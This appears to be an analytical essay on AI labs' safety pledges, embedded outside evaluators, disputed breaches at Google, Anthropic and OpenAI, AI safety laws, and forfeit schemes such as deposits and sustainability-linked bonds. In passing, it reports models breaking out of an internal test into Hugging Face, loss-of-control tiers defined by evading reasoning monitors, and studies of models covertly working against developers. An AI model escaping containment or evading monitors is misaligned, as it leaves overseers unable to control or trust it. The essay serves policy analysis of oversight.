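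Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting its board, and the Trust has to approve them. The policy calls for people who know how tests of dangerous capabilities can mislead and who have incentives to be candid. It rules out organisations with a financial stake in Anthropic. The individual reviewers, and anyone above them in their organisation, may not have a financial stake in the company or be related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone there. These restrictions could exclude a fair number of experts in a small field.

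Reviewers receive the report with only the redactions needed to comply with the law or protect Anthropic's legal rights. They comment on whether it contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, where they disagree, and how Anthropic could reduce the risk. They also assess the redactions in the public version, including whether the hidden material is relevant to any of their disagreements. Their published comments can include complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

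The Trust can request a review whether or not a threshold has been crossed, which is a useful safeguard if the company is slow to declare a crossing. But the policy allows such a review to be private, so the public may never learn what the reviewer concluded.

### How far OpenAI has carried out its promise

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators with employee-level access. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement in which it had accepted independent assessments of its safety controls.

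| Assessor | What it will examine | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI must confirm information from staff conversations before Apollo publishes it, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
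| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | The scope is narrower than METR proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | It can't publish results about models used only inside the company |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo considers it essential to have the right to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something its staff have said, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

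Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out stricter conditions. Transluce staff, whom OpenAI must approve, will have six weeks from early December to examine a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They will also see transcripts from past training and tests, and the documents behind OpenAI's safety cases. OpenAI will decide on any request for more access, and Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs.

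Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes over access and redactions. But Transluce cannot publish results about internal models, which is a serious gap because outsiders know least about those models.

This falls short of Altman's pledge. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and thinks well of the assessors, but points out that they can't use OpenAI's Slack and can talk only to certain people. None of the four will assess whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is what outsiders already check least.

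Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired also see the agreements as a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching outside evaluators bargain over small improvements in access and asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI ostensibly fired the three for sharing information improperly in an outside safety collaboration. He takes no position on whether the firings were justified, but thinks they may make current staff more careful about what they tell evaluators. The three are in a dispute with the company and so aren't neutral, but the assessors' own terms support what they say about access.

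OpenAI has therefore begun to carry out the promise but has not fulfilled it. Transluce expects a more complete assessment in early 2027, and METR and OpenAI are still discussing the scope of a broader study of monitoring.

### Size, independence and unsettled science

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag after Anthropic's October announcement that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He pointed out that large banks get teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and a process refined over decades. Six evaluators with employee-level access also have a large volume of documents to read, and any they don't reach go unreviewed.

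Outside evaluators can't read everything, but a small team can still learn a lot from a sample. Suppose a developer makes 1,000 safety decisions in a year and the evaluators have time to examine 100, chosen at random. If staff handled 30 of the 1,000 badly, the evaluators have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. If staff made only one bad decision, the chance is 10%. A small team can therefore discover that a company is careless, but it could easily miss a single disastrous decision. These figures hold only if the evaluators choose the sample. METR's team at Anthropic is in a good position to do that, while the assessors at OpenAI have to work within a scope agreed beforehand.

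Krell still prefers the arrangement to none, and wants the number of embedded evaluators to grow as models become more capable. Darin Fredde of Ridge Security, another security specialist quoted in the same article, thinks evaluators are much more likely to find what a company overlooked if they can see how it reached its answers.

The developer's control over evaluators' access is a harder problem. It can end an arrangement, narrow the next one or choose a friendlier evaluator. Evaluators who refuse payment still face this pressure, because they can do little work on frontier models without access to them. Anthropic's policy only partly addresses this by saying that reviewers should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue, reputation and success.

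METR's record partly addresses this concern. It published a critical review while Anthropic held a veto, and five months later it had more access than any other evaluator. But METR had agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. Nobody knows how a developer would treat an evaluator that publicly concluded its next model was too dangerous to release. The imaginary developer could reduce the pressure by giving its outside laboratory access for a fixed term, with no right to end it early over an unwelcome finding. Legally required audits could help more if the law also gave auditors a right of access.

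Cotra (2026) makes a different objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She thinks talk of auditing and verification puts "the cart before the horse", because the science of how people might lose control of AI is too young. Auditors need precise claims and an accepted way to test them, but she argues that companies make vague claims about this risk and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. Good results on alignment tests might only mean that training taught the model to do well on them.

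Cotra would prefer outsiders to produce new evidence, as scientists do, and publish as much of it as they can. Rival companies could then copy one another's methods and find out whether they work. Independent scientists, who stand to gain much less from fast progress, could join the debate about standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to rely on a lenient one. Cotra offers METR's Hugging Face investigation, which she worked on, as an imperfect example. METR published an account of its methods but not its prompts or code. She still thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can.

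Cotra's proposal depends on developers letting evaluators publish the evidence, and Anthropic's redactions in November show how far current practice is from that. A company might object less to an auditor's unfavourable verdict than to the release of technical details its rivals could use. She accepts that some redaction is unavoidable.

Her objection also applies much more to risk arguments than to pledged responses. Nobody yet knows how to prove that a powerful model is aligned, but an evaluator with the right records could determine whether OpenAI's monitors covered every training run they were supposed to, or whether Anthropic waited the full 14 days before using a new model in research.

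## What happens when a pledge is broken

Suppose the imaginary developer's hired attackers break its filters on day twelve, and the company releases the model anyway. The company has broken its pledge, but the pledge doesn't specify any consequences. The outside laboratory can publish what it knows, customers may leave and staff may resign, but nobody has to fix the filters or pay anything.

Breaches are rarely clear-cut. In one documented case, Google published a report late. In another, Anthropic left a safeguard off without noticing. In a third, OpenAI and its critics disagreed about what a sentence in OpenAI's pledge required.

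### A late model card at Google

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, a document that describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Google had twice promised this kind of public reporting, to the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul summit in 2024. It published the card on 16 April with few details about dangerous capabilities, and a fuller version later that month.

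Google replied that the March release was experimental and that it had tested the model for safety. This is a weak defence, because the public could already use the experimental version. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied. No penalty followed, because both sets of promises were voluntary.

The few weeks' delay mattered because Google DeepMind later reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached its alert threshold for cyberattacks. During those weeks, people used the model while outsiders had no published results to question. A drafter can close this gap by defining "release" as the first use by anyone outside the company, whatever the company calls that version.

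### Eleven months without biology filters

Anthropic pays contractors to talk to its models and give feedback. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to catch requests for help with biological weapons did not run on those conversations. The lapse covered 133 million chats (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*) and about 50,000 people. A setting meant for internal tests caused it. The setting turned off the blocking, as it was supposed to, but also turned off the labels that would have marked suspicious conversations for human review.

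The gap began in the same month that Anthropic introduced its stronger protections with Claude Opus 4, so its compliance, which otherwise looks exemplary, was incomplete almost from the start. Fifty thousand people are too many to trust without any monitoring, although Anthropic could argue that contractors are not customers and are easier to trace than strangers.

Afterwards, Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, search the conversations the company had kept. Staff read 62 that the model had flagged as high-risk and that did not come from the company's own test attackers. They found none in which Claude had given usable help with a weapon. This is good evidence against widespread misuse, but weaker evidence against a single case. If the search catches 90% of dangerous conversations, it would almost certainly find at least one if there were ten, but would have a 10% chance of missing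 the only one.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* disclosed the gap about four months after it ended. The report also raised the company's earlier rating of the risk from non-novel weapons, though to no higher than "low". The February report had not covered the contractor system, so readers had been relying on a risk rating that left out millions of unfiltered conversations.

Anthropic committed in its policy to publicly report noteworthy deviations, and it did so. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz was grateful for disclosures he thought the company did not have to make, and said he would have expected mistakes at least as bad. Punishing a company heavily for such candour could make other companies less likely to look for their own errors or report them.

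### A disputed sentence at OpenAI

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released on 5 February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as having High capability for cyberattacks. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the model had passed the company's thresholds on all three of its main hacking tests. OpenAI could no longer rule out High capability, though it was not certain the model had it.

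OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model rated High for cyberattacks. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. The group argued that OpenAI had broken both the framework and the California law that requires companies to follow their frameworks (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

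OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and disagreed that they were ambiguous.

OpenAI's own system card makes its position harder to defend. In it, the company said that its monitoring of internal use worked only after the fact and would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal deployment. If the critics read the framework correctly, OpenAI had not met it. The company also admitted that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous tasks.

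OpenAI also applied the burden of proof differently to the two abilities. It treated the model as High in hacking because it could not rule that out, but as lacking autonomy because it had no evidence of autonomy. If it had also required evidence to rule out autonomy, it would probably have needed the safeguards even on its own reading.

OpenAI's reading makes some sense, since a model that can't stay on task for long is less able to carry out sabotage. The company also published that reading on the day of release. But it could have amended the framework first. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed.

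California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and there seems to have been no public ruling on the disputed sentence. A company could avoid this kind of dispute by promising to follow the stricter reading of any unclear sentence in its pledge until it publishes an amendment.

### Consequences inside a framework

The frameworks plan for breaches mostly through internal procedures. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, staff could report suspected breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer and were promised protection from retaliation. Complaints about the officer could go to the board. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, any employee can raise a concern, and OpenAI promises to investigate it and take corrective action if it proves justified.

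| Consequence | Where it appears | Does it involve an outsider? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff report to the company | Anthropic (version 2.2), OpenAI | No |
| Investigation and correction | Anthropic (version 2.2), OpenAI | No |
| Notice of serious cases to the board | Anthropic (version 2.2) | Only if board members from outside the company count |
| Public account of deviations | Anthropic | The public learns of them, usually later |
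| Roughly yearly review of procedures | Anthropic | Yes, a third party |
| Report of a safety incident | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Yes, the authorities, if the law requires it |
| Plan to correct a breach of the EU's code | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | The framework names nobody |

None of these is a penalty. The third party that reviews Anthropic's procedures can report a missed step but cannot order the company to make up for it. Of the outsiders in the table, only the authorities have real power, which comes from the law.

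### What the law punishes

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that develop very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. According to Nolan, the law also prohibits misleading statements about compliance. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Johnston's explanation that companies choose the rules, and then "you have to follow through".

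New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, works in much the same way. The European Union's AI Act instead requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, whatever they have promised. Developers can follow the Act's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they are meeting those duties.

| Law | Does it punish a breach of the company's own framework? | Who enforces it | Maximum fine | Can the company rewrite the framework first? |
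|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | Yes | Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Yes, under rules modelled on California's |
| EU, AI Act | Indirectly, if the breach also breaks a duty in the Act | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, but the Act's duties stay the same |

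The European fines can be much larger, up to $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in yearly sales. Suppose that releasing a model without a promised filter would bring in an extra $100 million. A $1 million fine would barely affect the decision even if it were certain, but a $1.5 billion fine would outweigh the gain if the company thought it had more than about a 7% chance of paying it. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which could cost more than the fine.

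California's fines could add up if a court counted each release or each day as a separate violation. But the law's main effect probably comes from publicity and the threat of an investigation in which officials can demand internal records.

Developers' right to rewrite their pledges further weakens the American laws. The imaginary developer could change "thirty days" to "ten" on Monday, release its model on Tuesday, and take up to thirty days to publish the change. Until then, the public might be relying on a promise that no longer existed. The ban on misleading statements may limit this, especially if the company kept citing the old text. The European approach is stronger because a company cannot amend the AI Act.

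Illinois' SB 315 adds audits from 2028. An auditor could have checked whether Anthropic's filters covered the contractor conversations, or whether OpenAI had the monitoring it described. Audits would help less with the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, where the two sides mostly agreed on the facts but disagreed about what a sentence meant.

### One framework for the law and another for the company

These laws apply to a particular document, which the company can choose. OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, as both the framework that California requires and its public summary for the EU's Code. This framework overlaps with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which contains the practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

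| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident |
| Dangers with levels | Biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control; manipulation has no defined levels yet |
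| Levels | High and Critical | Three tiers |
| Response at the top level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards | No express halt; no deployment while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Exception for rivals' conduct | Yes | None |
| Changes | Leadership approves, and the board can reverse it | The legal team oversees them; material ones go to a board committee and into a public log within 30 days |

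In cybersecurity and biology, the second and third tiers of the framework OpenAI has designated under California law use almost the same wording as High and Critical in its Preparedness Framework. The legal framework looks stricter because it counts a disaster with 51 deaths, but that lower death toll doesn't make a model reach those tiers any sooner. It also leaves out the promise to halt development, the most demanding one in the Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI continued developing a Critical model without specifying safeguards, it would break the Preparedness Framework, but it is less clear that it would break the legal one.

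The legal framework adds loss of control, a danger that the older framework handles only partly. A model reaches the second of the three loss-of-control tiers if it matches an expert on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. At the third tier, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that it is escaping human control. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory.

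In a second complaint, in September, The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times. Forlini reports that OpenAI had not published a tier in any category for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or Astra in September. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied, and pointed to its system cards and to the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

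The complaint is weaker for cyberattacks than for loss of control. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cyberattacks, and the third tier is defined in nearly the same way as Critical, so a reader can work out the missing number. For loss of control, the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment, so a reader has no rating to convert. That omission is awkward for OpenAI because its models had broken into Hugging Face that July.

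OpenAI's best defence may be the wording of its framework. The framework says that OpenAI uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it promises to publish "details" of assessments without specifying that these will include a tier. It doesn't attach mitigations to particular tiers, although Forlini writes that each tier comes with its own. OpenAI promises only to match its measures to the model's capability and reduce the risk to an acceptable level. An outsider would struggle to prove that a company had broken such a promise.

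Anthropic has also written a separate document for California, its Frontier Compliance Framework. Calvin, in a list of criticisms that Mowshowitz reproduces, calls it weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy and says it contains no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Amodei defends both the framework and the policy's revisions as necessary flexibility. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that Anthropic will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real" if necessary.

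A company has a sensible reason to keep its ambitious goals and its legal duties in separate documents. If every ambitious goal became a legal duty, its lawyers would advise it to set fewer of them. But anyone who wants to know whether breaking a pledge was also illegal has to check which document it was in.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The largest legal action so far does not seem to depend on a framework. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that he widened it with a subpoena covering other incidents and risks. He sued OpenAI on 16 November.

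The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices. The department says a break-in was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. Attorney General Bonta blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety.

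OpenAI had already called the attack a "warning shot" and said it was strengthening its controls and building more isolated places to test its agents. The allegations are still unproven, and no court has decided whether careless testing of an AI model can be a public nuisance.

General laws like these could cover conduct that the pledges did not. The models broke out during an internal test, before OpenAI had rated any model Critical, and its legal framework covers internal models only in some cases. A prosecutor relying on the framework alone might struggle to identify which promise OpenAI broke. Bonta's claims rest on laws against endangering the public and deception, which OpenAI cannot amend.

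California's lawsuit against OpenAI accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). That accusation could be the part of the suit that matters most for other developers. If it succeeds, a developer that advertises a safeguard it doesn't have could face liability, even if it made the claim in a blog post.

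### Promises to investors

Anthropic's share offering made its threshold for automated research subject to securities law. In the United States, people who buy shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement was false about something important, or was misleading because it left out a fact. They generally don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them.

Zinner notes that when Anthropic declared the threshold met, it also removed a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. That sentence might still have been literally true, since the determination was based on future models, but keeping it could have misled readers about how close the danger was.

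American law usually gives companies some protection for forecasts, but not in an initial public offering. A company can still defend a forecast as an honest opinion if it had a reasonable basis and didn't hide facts that undercut it. If investors sued over the determination, Anthropic might therefore have to show a court the forecasts it has redacted.

Investors' claims can be much larger than California's fines. Suppose a company sells 100 million shares at $50, and they fall to $45 when investors learn that it hid the crossing of a capability threshold. The buyers could claim up to $500 million, unless the company proved that something else had caused the fall.

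But securities law protects buyers of shares, and their interests can differ from the public's. If a company abandons a safeguard and makes more money, its shares may rise, leaving investors with no loss to claim. The company can also protect itself by warning investors of the risks. Anthropic's filing says that, as Claude speeds up the company's work, Anthropic "may lose visibility" into some processes in ways that people may find hard to understand and control. A court could treat this as fair notice, even though the warning doesn't make the work safer.

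### The White House accord and Amodei's proposal

On 29 September, leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed an accord on "super intelligence" with President Trump. CBS News describes it as a "joint commitment" and a "statement of principles" under which the companies voluntarily accept "robust internal controls". The accord sets no legal penalty for a company that breaks it, though it may make a broken promise more embarrassing.

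Amodei signed it, and according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he welcomed it but argued that a single company's retreat from its voluntary commitments could be enough to endanger the public. The law he proposed in his essay of 30 November would require testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, let regulators block models they judged too risky, and put embedded evaluators inside companies. It would also contain these rules:

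- Companies would assess the risks before training new frontier models or using them internally.
- A much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to improve its successors.
- A company could not train or deploy a model past certain capability thresholds unless its safety and security had improved to match.

At present, a developer can cross its own threshold and argue about it afterwards. Under this proposal, a regulator would have the power to block, so the developer might need its agreement to continue and could not avoid this by rewriting its framework. But the proposal, as Mathur describes it, doesn't specify who would set the thresholds. If the companies drafted them, the law could end up with the same vague wording as today's frameworks.

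Amodei is also asking the whole industry to wait 90 days, far longer than the 14 days in Anthropic's own rule. If a new model made research 20% faster, a developer would lose about 15 days of progress by waiting 90 days, compared with a little over two under Anthropic's rule. If the model doubled the speed of research, the developer would lose 45 days.

He wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the new rules. That would stop a company from using a completed risk assessment as a defense in court.

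This position is firmer than the one Anthropic seemed to take in its earlier lobbying. Calvin's criticisms include a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. He says it would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it extremely hard for the federal government to block a model. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better.

Mowshowitz supports the call for independently audited risk assessments but doubts that a law could easily stop a company from gaming them. A developer could produce hundreds of pages that covered every required heading and still left out what mattered. The result would depend on who audits the reports and what they can do about a bad one. Evaluators embedded in the company might help, since they could notice something like the contractor conversations, which a test of the finished model would miss.

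Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want the law to go further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that they have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". It also reports that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable. Trump has argued for lighter rules, warning that strict ones could let China catch up.

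## How these pledges differ from schemes with money at stake

A developer that breaks a capability pledge loses no money unless a court or regulator makes it pay. In other fields, people often back conditional promises with monetary commitment schemes, in which somebody forfeits, pays or collects money depending on whether a stated condition is met.

### Five ways to attach money to a promise

Under a deposit contract, a smoker who wants to quit can hand $100 to a bank. The bank returns it if she passes a nicotine test six months later and gives it to charity if she fails. If she keeps her promise, she loses only the use of the money for six months.

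A performance bond guarantees that a company will finish a job. In the United States, a company must post one before it gets a permit to mine coal, as security for restoring the land afterwards. *Reclamation Cost Estimates and Posted Reclamation Performance Bonds*, from OSMRE, the federal office that oversees surface mining, explains that the bond must be large enough for the regulator to restore the land itself. Under the rules of the North Dakota Public Service Commission, inspectors visit the site before the company gets its bond back, and the company forfeits the bond if it loses its permit or goes out of business.

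Mining companies can pledge cash or other assets, or pay a surety company to guarantee the sum. *Reclamation Performance Bonds*, a government overview, also describes self-bonds, which are legally binding corporate promises without separate collateral. Only companies that pass financial tests can use them. A self-bond is cheap to provide but may be worth very little if the company goes bankrupt, which is one of the events it is meant to cover.

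A company can also borrow money on terms that get worse if it misses a target. With a sustainability-linked bond, it typically pays investors a higher interest rate if, for example, it has not cut its carbon emissions to a stated level by a stated year.

An assurance contract binds nobody until enough parties have joined. Suppose five developers each offer to hold back a certain kind of model, and to put $1 billion into escrow, on condition that all five sign. If only four sign, they get their money back. A developer can therefore sign without fear of being the only one holding back. Once the contract takes effect, each developer may still be tempted to cheat, so it must stand to lose its escrow money if it does.

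In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens. A price of 30 cents means the traders collectively put the chance at roughly 30%. The imaginary developer could open a market on whether the outside laboratory will find that its model gives novices substantial help. It could treat the price as advice, or promise to delay the release while the price is above 20 cents. The price might reflect the knowledge of people who think the company's own tests were too easy.

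If a prediction market's price triggers a decision, developers have a reason to manipulate it. When few people trade, a developer with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake could push the price down for a few million. The trigger can also make the forecast unreliable. If a high price on "this model will cause a disaster" always stops the release, traders will expect no disaster, so the price will fall and the release will go ahead. A market on the laboratory's finding works better because the finding doesn't depend on whether the developer releases the model.

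### What a deposit did for smokers

*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) describes the trial that provides the best evidence on deposits, which involved 2,000 smokers on the Philippine island of Mindanao. A local bank offered 781 of them, chosen at random, an account that paid no interest and allowed no withdrawals for six months. Opening an account required at least 50 pesos, about $1, and a bank employee visited most account holders weekly to collect more. Those who passed a urine test at the end got their money back, and the bank gave the other deposits to charity.

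Only 83 people, or 11%, signed up. They deposited about 550 pesos on average, roughly a fifth of a month's income. A year after the start, the bank gave a surprise test to everyone it could find, with no deposit at stake. People offered the account were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, in which 9% to 15% passed. The ranges reflect different assumptions about the roughly 40% of people the bank never tested.

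This relative gain, more than a third, is large but imprecise. The 95% interval around the lowest estimate runs from about zero to seven points. The trial also can't separate the effect of the money from that of a weekly visitor who might notice the smell of smoke. Two of the three researchers disclosed ties to a company that offers commitment contracts online.

Two thirds of those who signed failed the six-month test and lost their deposits, so having money at stake often wasn't enough. Before the offer, 74% of those who signed had expected to quit within six months, compared with 48% of those who declined. A voluntary forfeit for AI developers would probably also appeal most to companies that already intended to keep their pledges.

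The urine test had two weaknesses. Smokers knew the date of the six-month test in advance and could pass by abstaining for a few days. Of the 29 account holders who passed it, 15 later failed or missed the surprise test. The result could also be disputed. One client's test strip turned blue, a colour that wasn't on the scale, probably because of a tuberculosis medicine. The researchers counted it as a failure, but the bank returned the client's money. Tests of dangerous capabilities can produce disputed results too.

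### Enel's missed emissions target

Enel, an Italian energy company, is the largest corporate issuer of sustainability-linked bonds. It promised investors that by 2023 its power plants would emit no more than 148 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. TwentyFour Asset Management's *Small miss for Enel, big step for the sector* gives the actual figure as 160 grams. Enel said it had burned more coal than expected because Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted gas supplies.

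The interest rate on ten Enel bonds rose by a quarter of a percentage point after the company missed a target tied to them. Energy Connects' *Enel Forced to Raise Coupons on $11 Billion of ESG Bonds* reports that five were euro bonds worth €5.75 billion, and that the miss also affected dollar notes worth $4.75 billion. Enel had linked loans to the same target, including a €13.5 billion credit facility, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). The rate on those loans rose by a twentieth of a percentage point.

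The bonds worked as designed. Nobody had to decide whether the war was a good excuse, because the contract depended on the emissions figure. If Enel had made only a public pledge, it could have explained the miss and perhaps kept most of its reputation without paying anything.

But the penalty was tiny for a company of Enel's size. IEEFA, an energy finance institute, estimated the extra interest on the bonds at about €25 million a year, or 1% of Enel's interest expense. Enel also knew roughly how much it would owe, as S&P Global (2023) reported in May 2023 that the company estimated about €80 million over the life of the bonds. TwentyFour Asset Management calculated a similar figure, €83 million, after the miss. The Star's *More ESG bond-risk trigger events likely* (2023) quotes analysts who thought such sums would "barely move the dial".

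Enel's emissions per kilowatt-hour still fell by 30% in 2023. One company's record can't show how much of that drop the bonds caused, or whether a larger penalty would have closed the remaining gap.

The extra interest went to Enel's investors, not to anyone harmed by its emissions. GlobalCapital's *After its step-up, Enel should issue an SLB* (2024) describes this as both penalising the issuer and compensating the investors. On the day Enel notified investors, an affected bond did better than a comparable one without the link to emissions, so the holders profited from the failure. This is fairly harmless because they couldn't have caused it. A scheme that paid the people who judge whether the promise was kept would be much riskier.

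### Six points of comparison

| | What triggers it | Who judges | Is the consequence automatic? | Who receives it | Can the promiser revise it? | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability pledge | A determination that a model has crossed a threshold | Usually the developer | No | Nobody | Yes, usually alone | Reputation, and sometimes legal trouble |
| Smoker's deposit | A failed or missed nicotine test | The bank | Yes, in principle | A charity | Not for six months | The whole deposit |
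| Mine bond | Failure to restore the land, or loss of the permit | The regulator | No, the regulator starts the process | The regulator, to pay for the work | Not alone | Up to the full bond |
| Enel's bonds | A missed emissions target | Nobody, once the figure is settled | Yes | Investors | Not alone | About €25 million a year |
| Assurance contract | Enough parties sign, and one later defects | Whoever the contract names | If the contract makes it so | Whoever the contract names | Not alone, once in force | Any money in escrow |
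| Prediction market | An event, or a price | The market's operator | Payment is; a decision only if someone has promised it | Traders who bet correctly | Not for contracts already sold | Lost bets, but nothing for ignoring the price |

The most important difference is what triggers the consequence. A smoker who fails her test or a mining company that abandons its site has broken a promise, but a developer whose model crosses a capability threshold breaks its pledge only if it then fails to respond.

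Even then, someone at the company usually has to choose to act. Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve published frameworks on whether the developer commits to halting development when its safeguards fall short. Eight scored 25% or less, and none scored above 50%. xAI said it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". Someone has to interpret almost every word of that, whereas Enel's contract automatically added a quarter of a percentage point to its interest rate.

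Developers can also revise their pledges on their own, while changing a contract with investors or a regulator normally requires the other side's consent. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a technical way to make commitments similarly hard to change. A developer could lock its computing hardware to a set of rules for a fixed time, with no way to unlock it early, and prove to others that it had done so. If developers agreed to renew their commitments well before they expired, a missed renewal would give the others early warning that a developer might be about to leave. The lock could enforce a limit that hardware can measure, but it wouldn't show whether a model helps novices make weapons.

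### How large a forfeit would have to be

Suppose a developer would gain $750 million by breaking its pledge, for instance by releasing a model before its filters are ready, and outsiders have a 50% chance of finding out. If G is the gain, p is the chance of detection and F is the forfeit, the developer can expect to make

G − p × F

by breaking the pledge. This is negative only if F is greater than G / p, so the forfeit must exceed $1.5 billion. A forfeit equal to the gain would not be enough, because the developer would keep the $750 million half the time and merely break even the rest.

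Better detection can greatly reduce the forfeit needed. If embedded evaluators raised the chance of detection to 90%, a forfeit of about $833 million would be enough, whereas a 10% chance would require $7.5 billion. The forfeit could also fall from $1.5 billion to $1 billion if exposure would cost the developer $500 million in lost customers.

By this measure, a penalty like Enel's would be far too small. Even if detection were certain, the penalty would deter the developer only if the gain were below about €83 million.

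Designers of digital payment systems follow the same rule. *An Extended Pattern Collection for Blockchain-based Applications* (2025) notes that a security deposit is normally larger than the profit from cheating, which ties up participants' money and shuts some of them out. If the developer's $1.5 billion deposit earns 4% a year but the same money could earn 10% in the business, the developer gives up $90 million a year. A large company could afford that, but a small one might not be able to raise the deposit.

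The gain is the least certain number in the calculation. The market value of an early release can be roughly estimated. But being first to automate AI research might be worth many times $750 million to a company that believes the winner will dominate the industry, and then no deposit it could realistically raise would be large enough.

### Why the payment should not depend on the test result

A forfeit can also make testing worse. Suppose the developer loses its $1.5 billion if a test shows that its model has crossed the threshold. The test has a 60% chance of showing a crossing with thorough elicitation and a 20% chance with weak elicitation. The expected loss is $900 million in the first case and $300 million in the second, so testing badly saves the developer $600 million on average. Staff could weaken the test without falsifying anything, by giving the model fewer attempts or a worse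 search tool.

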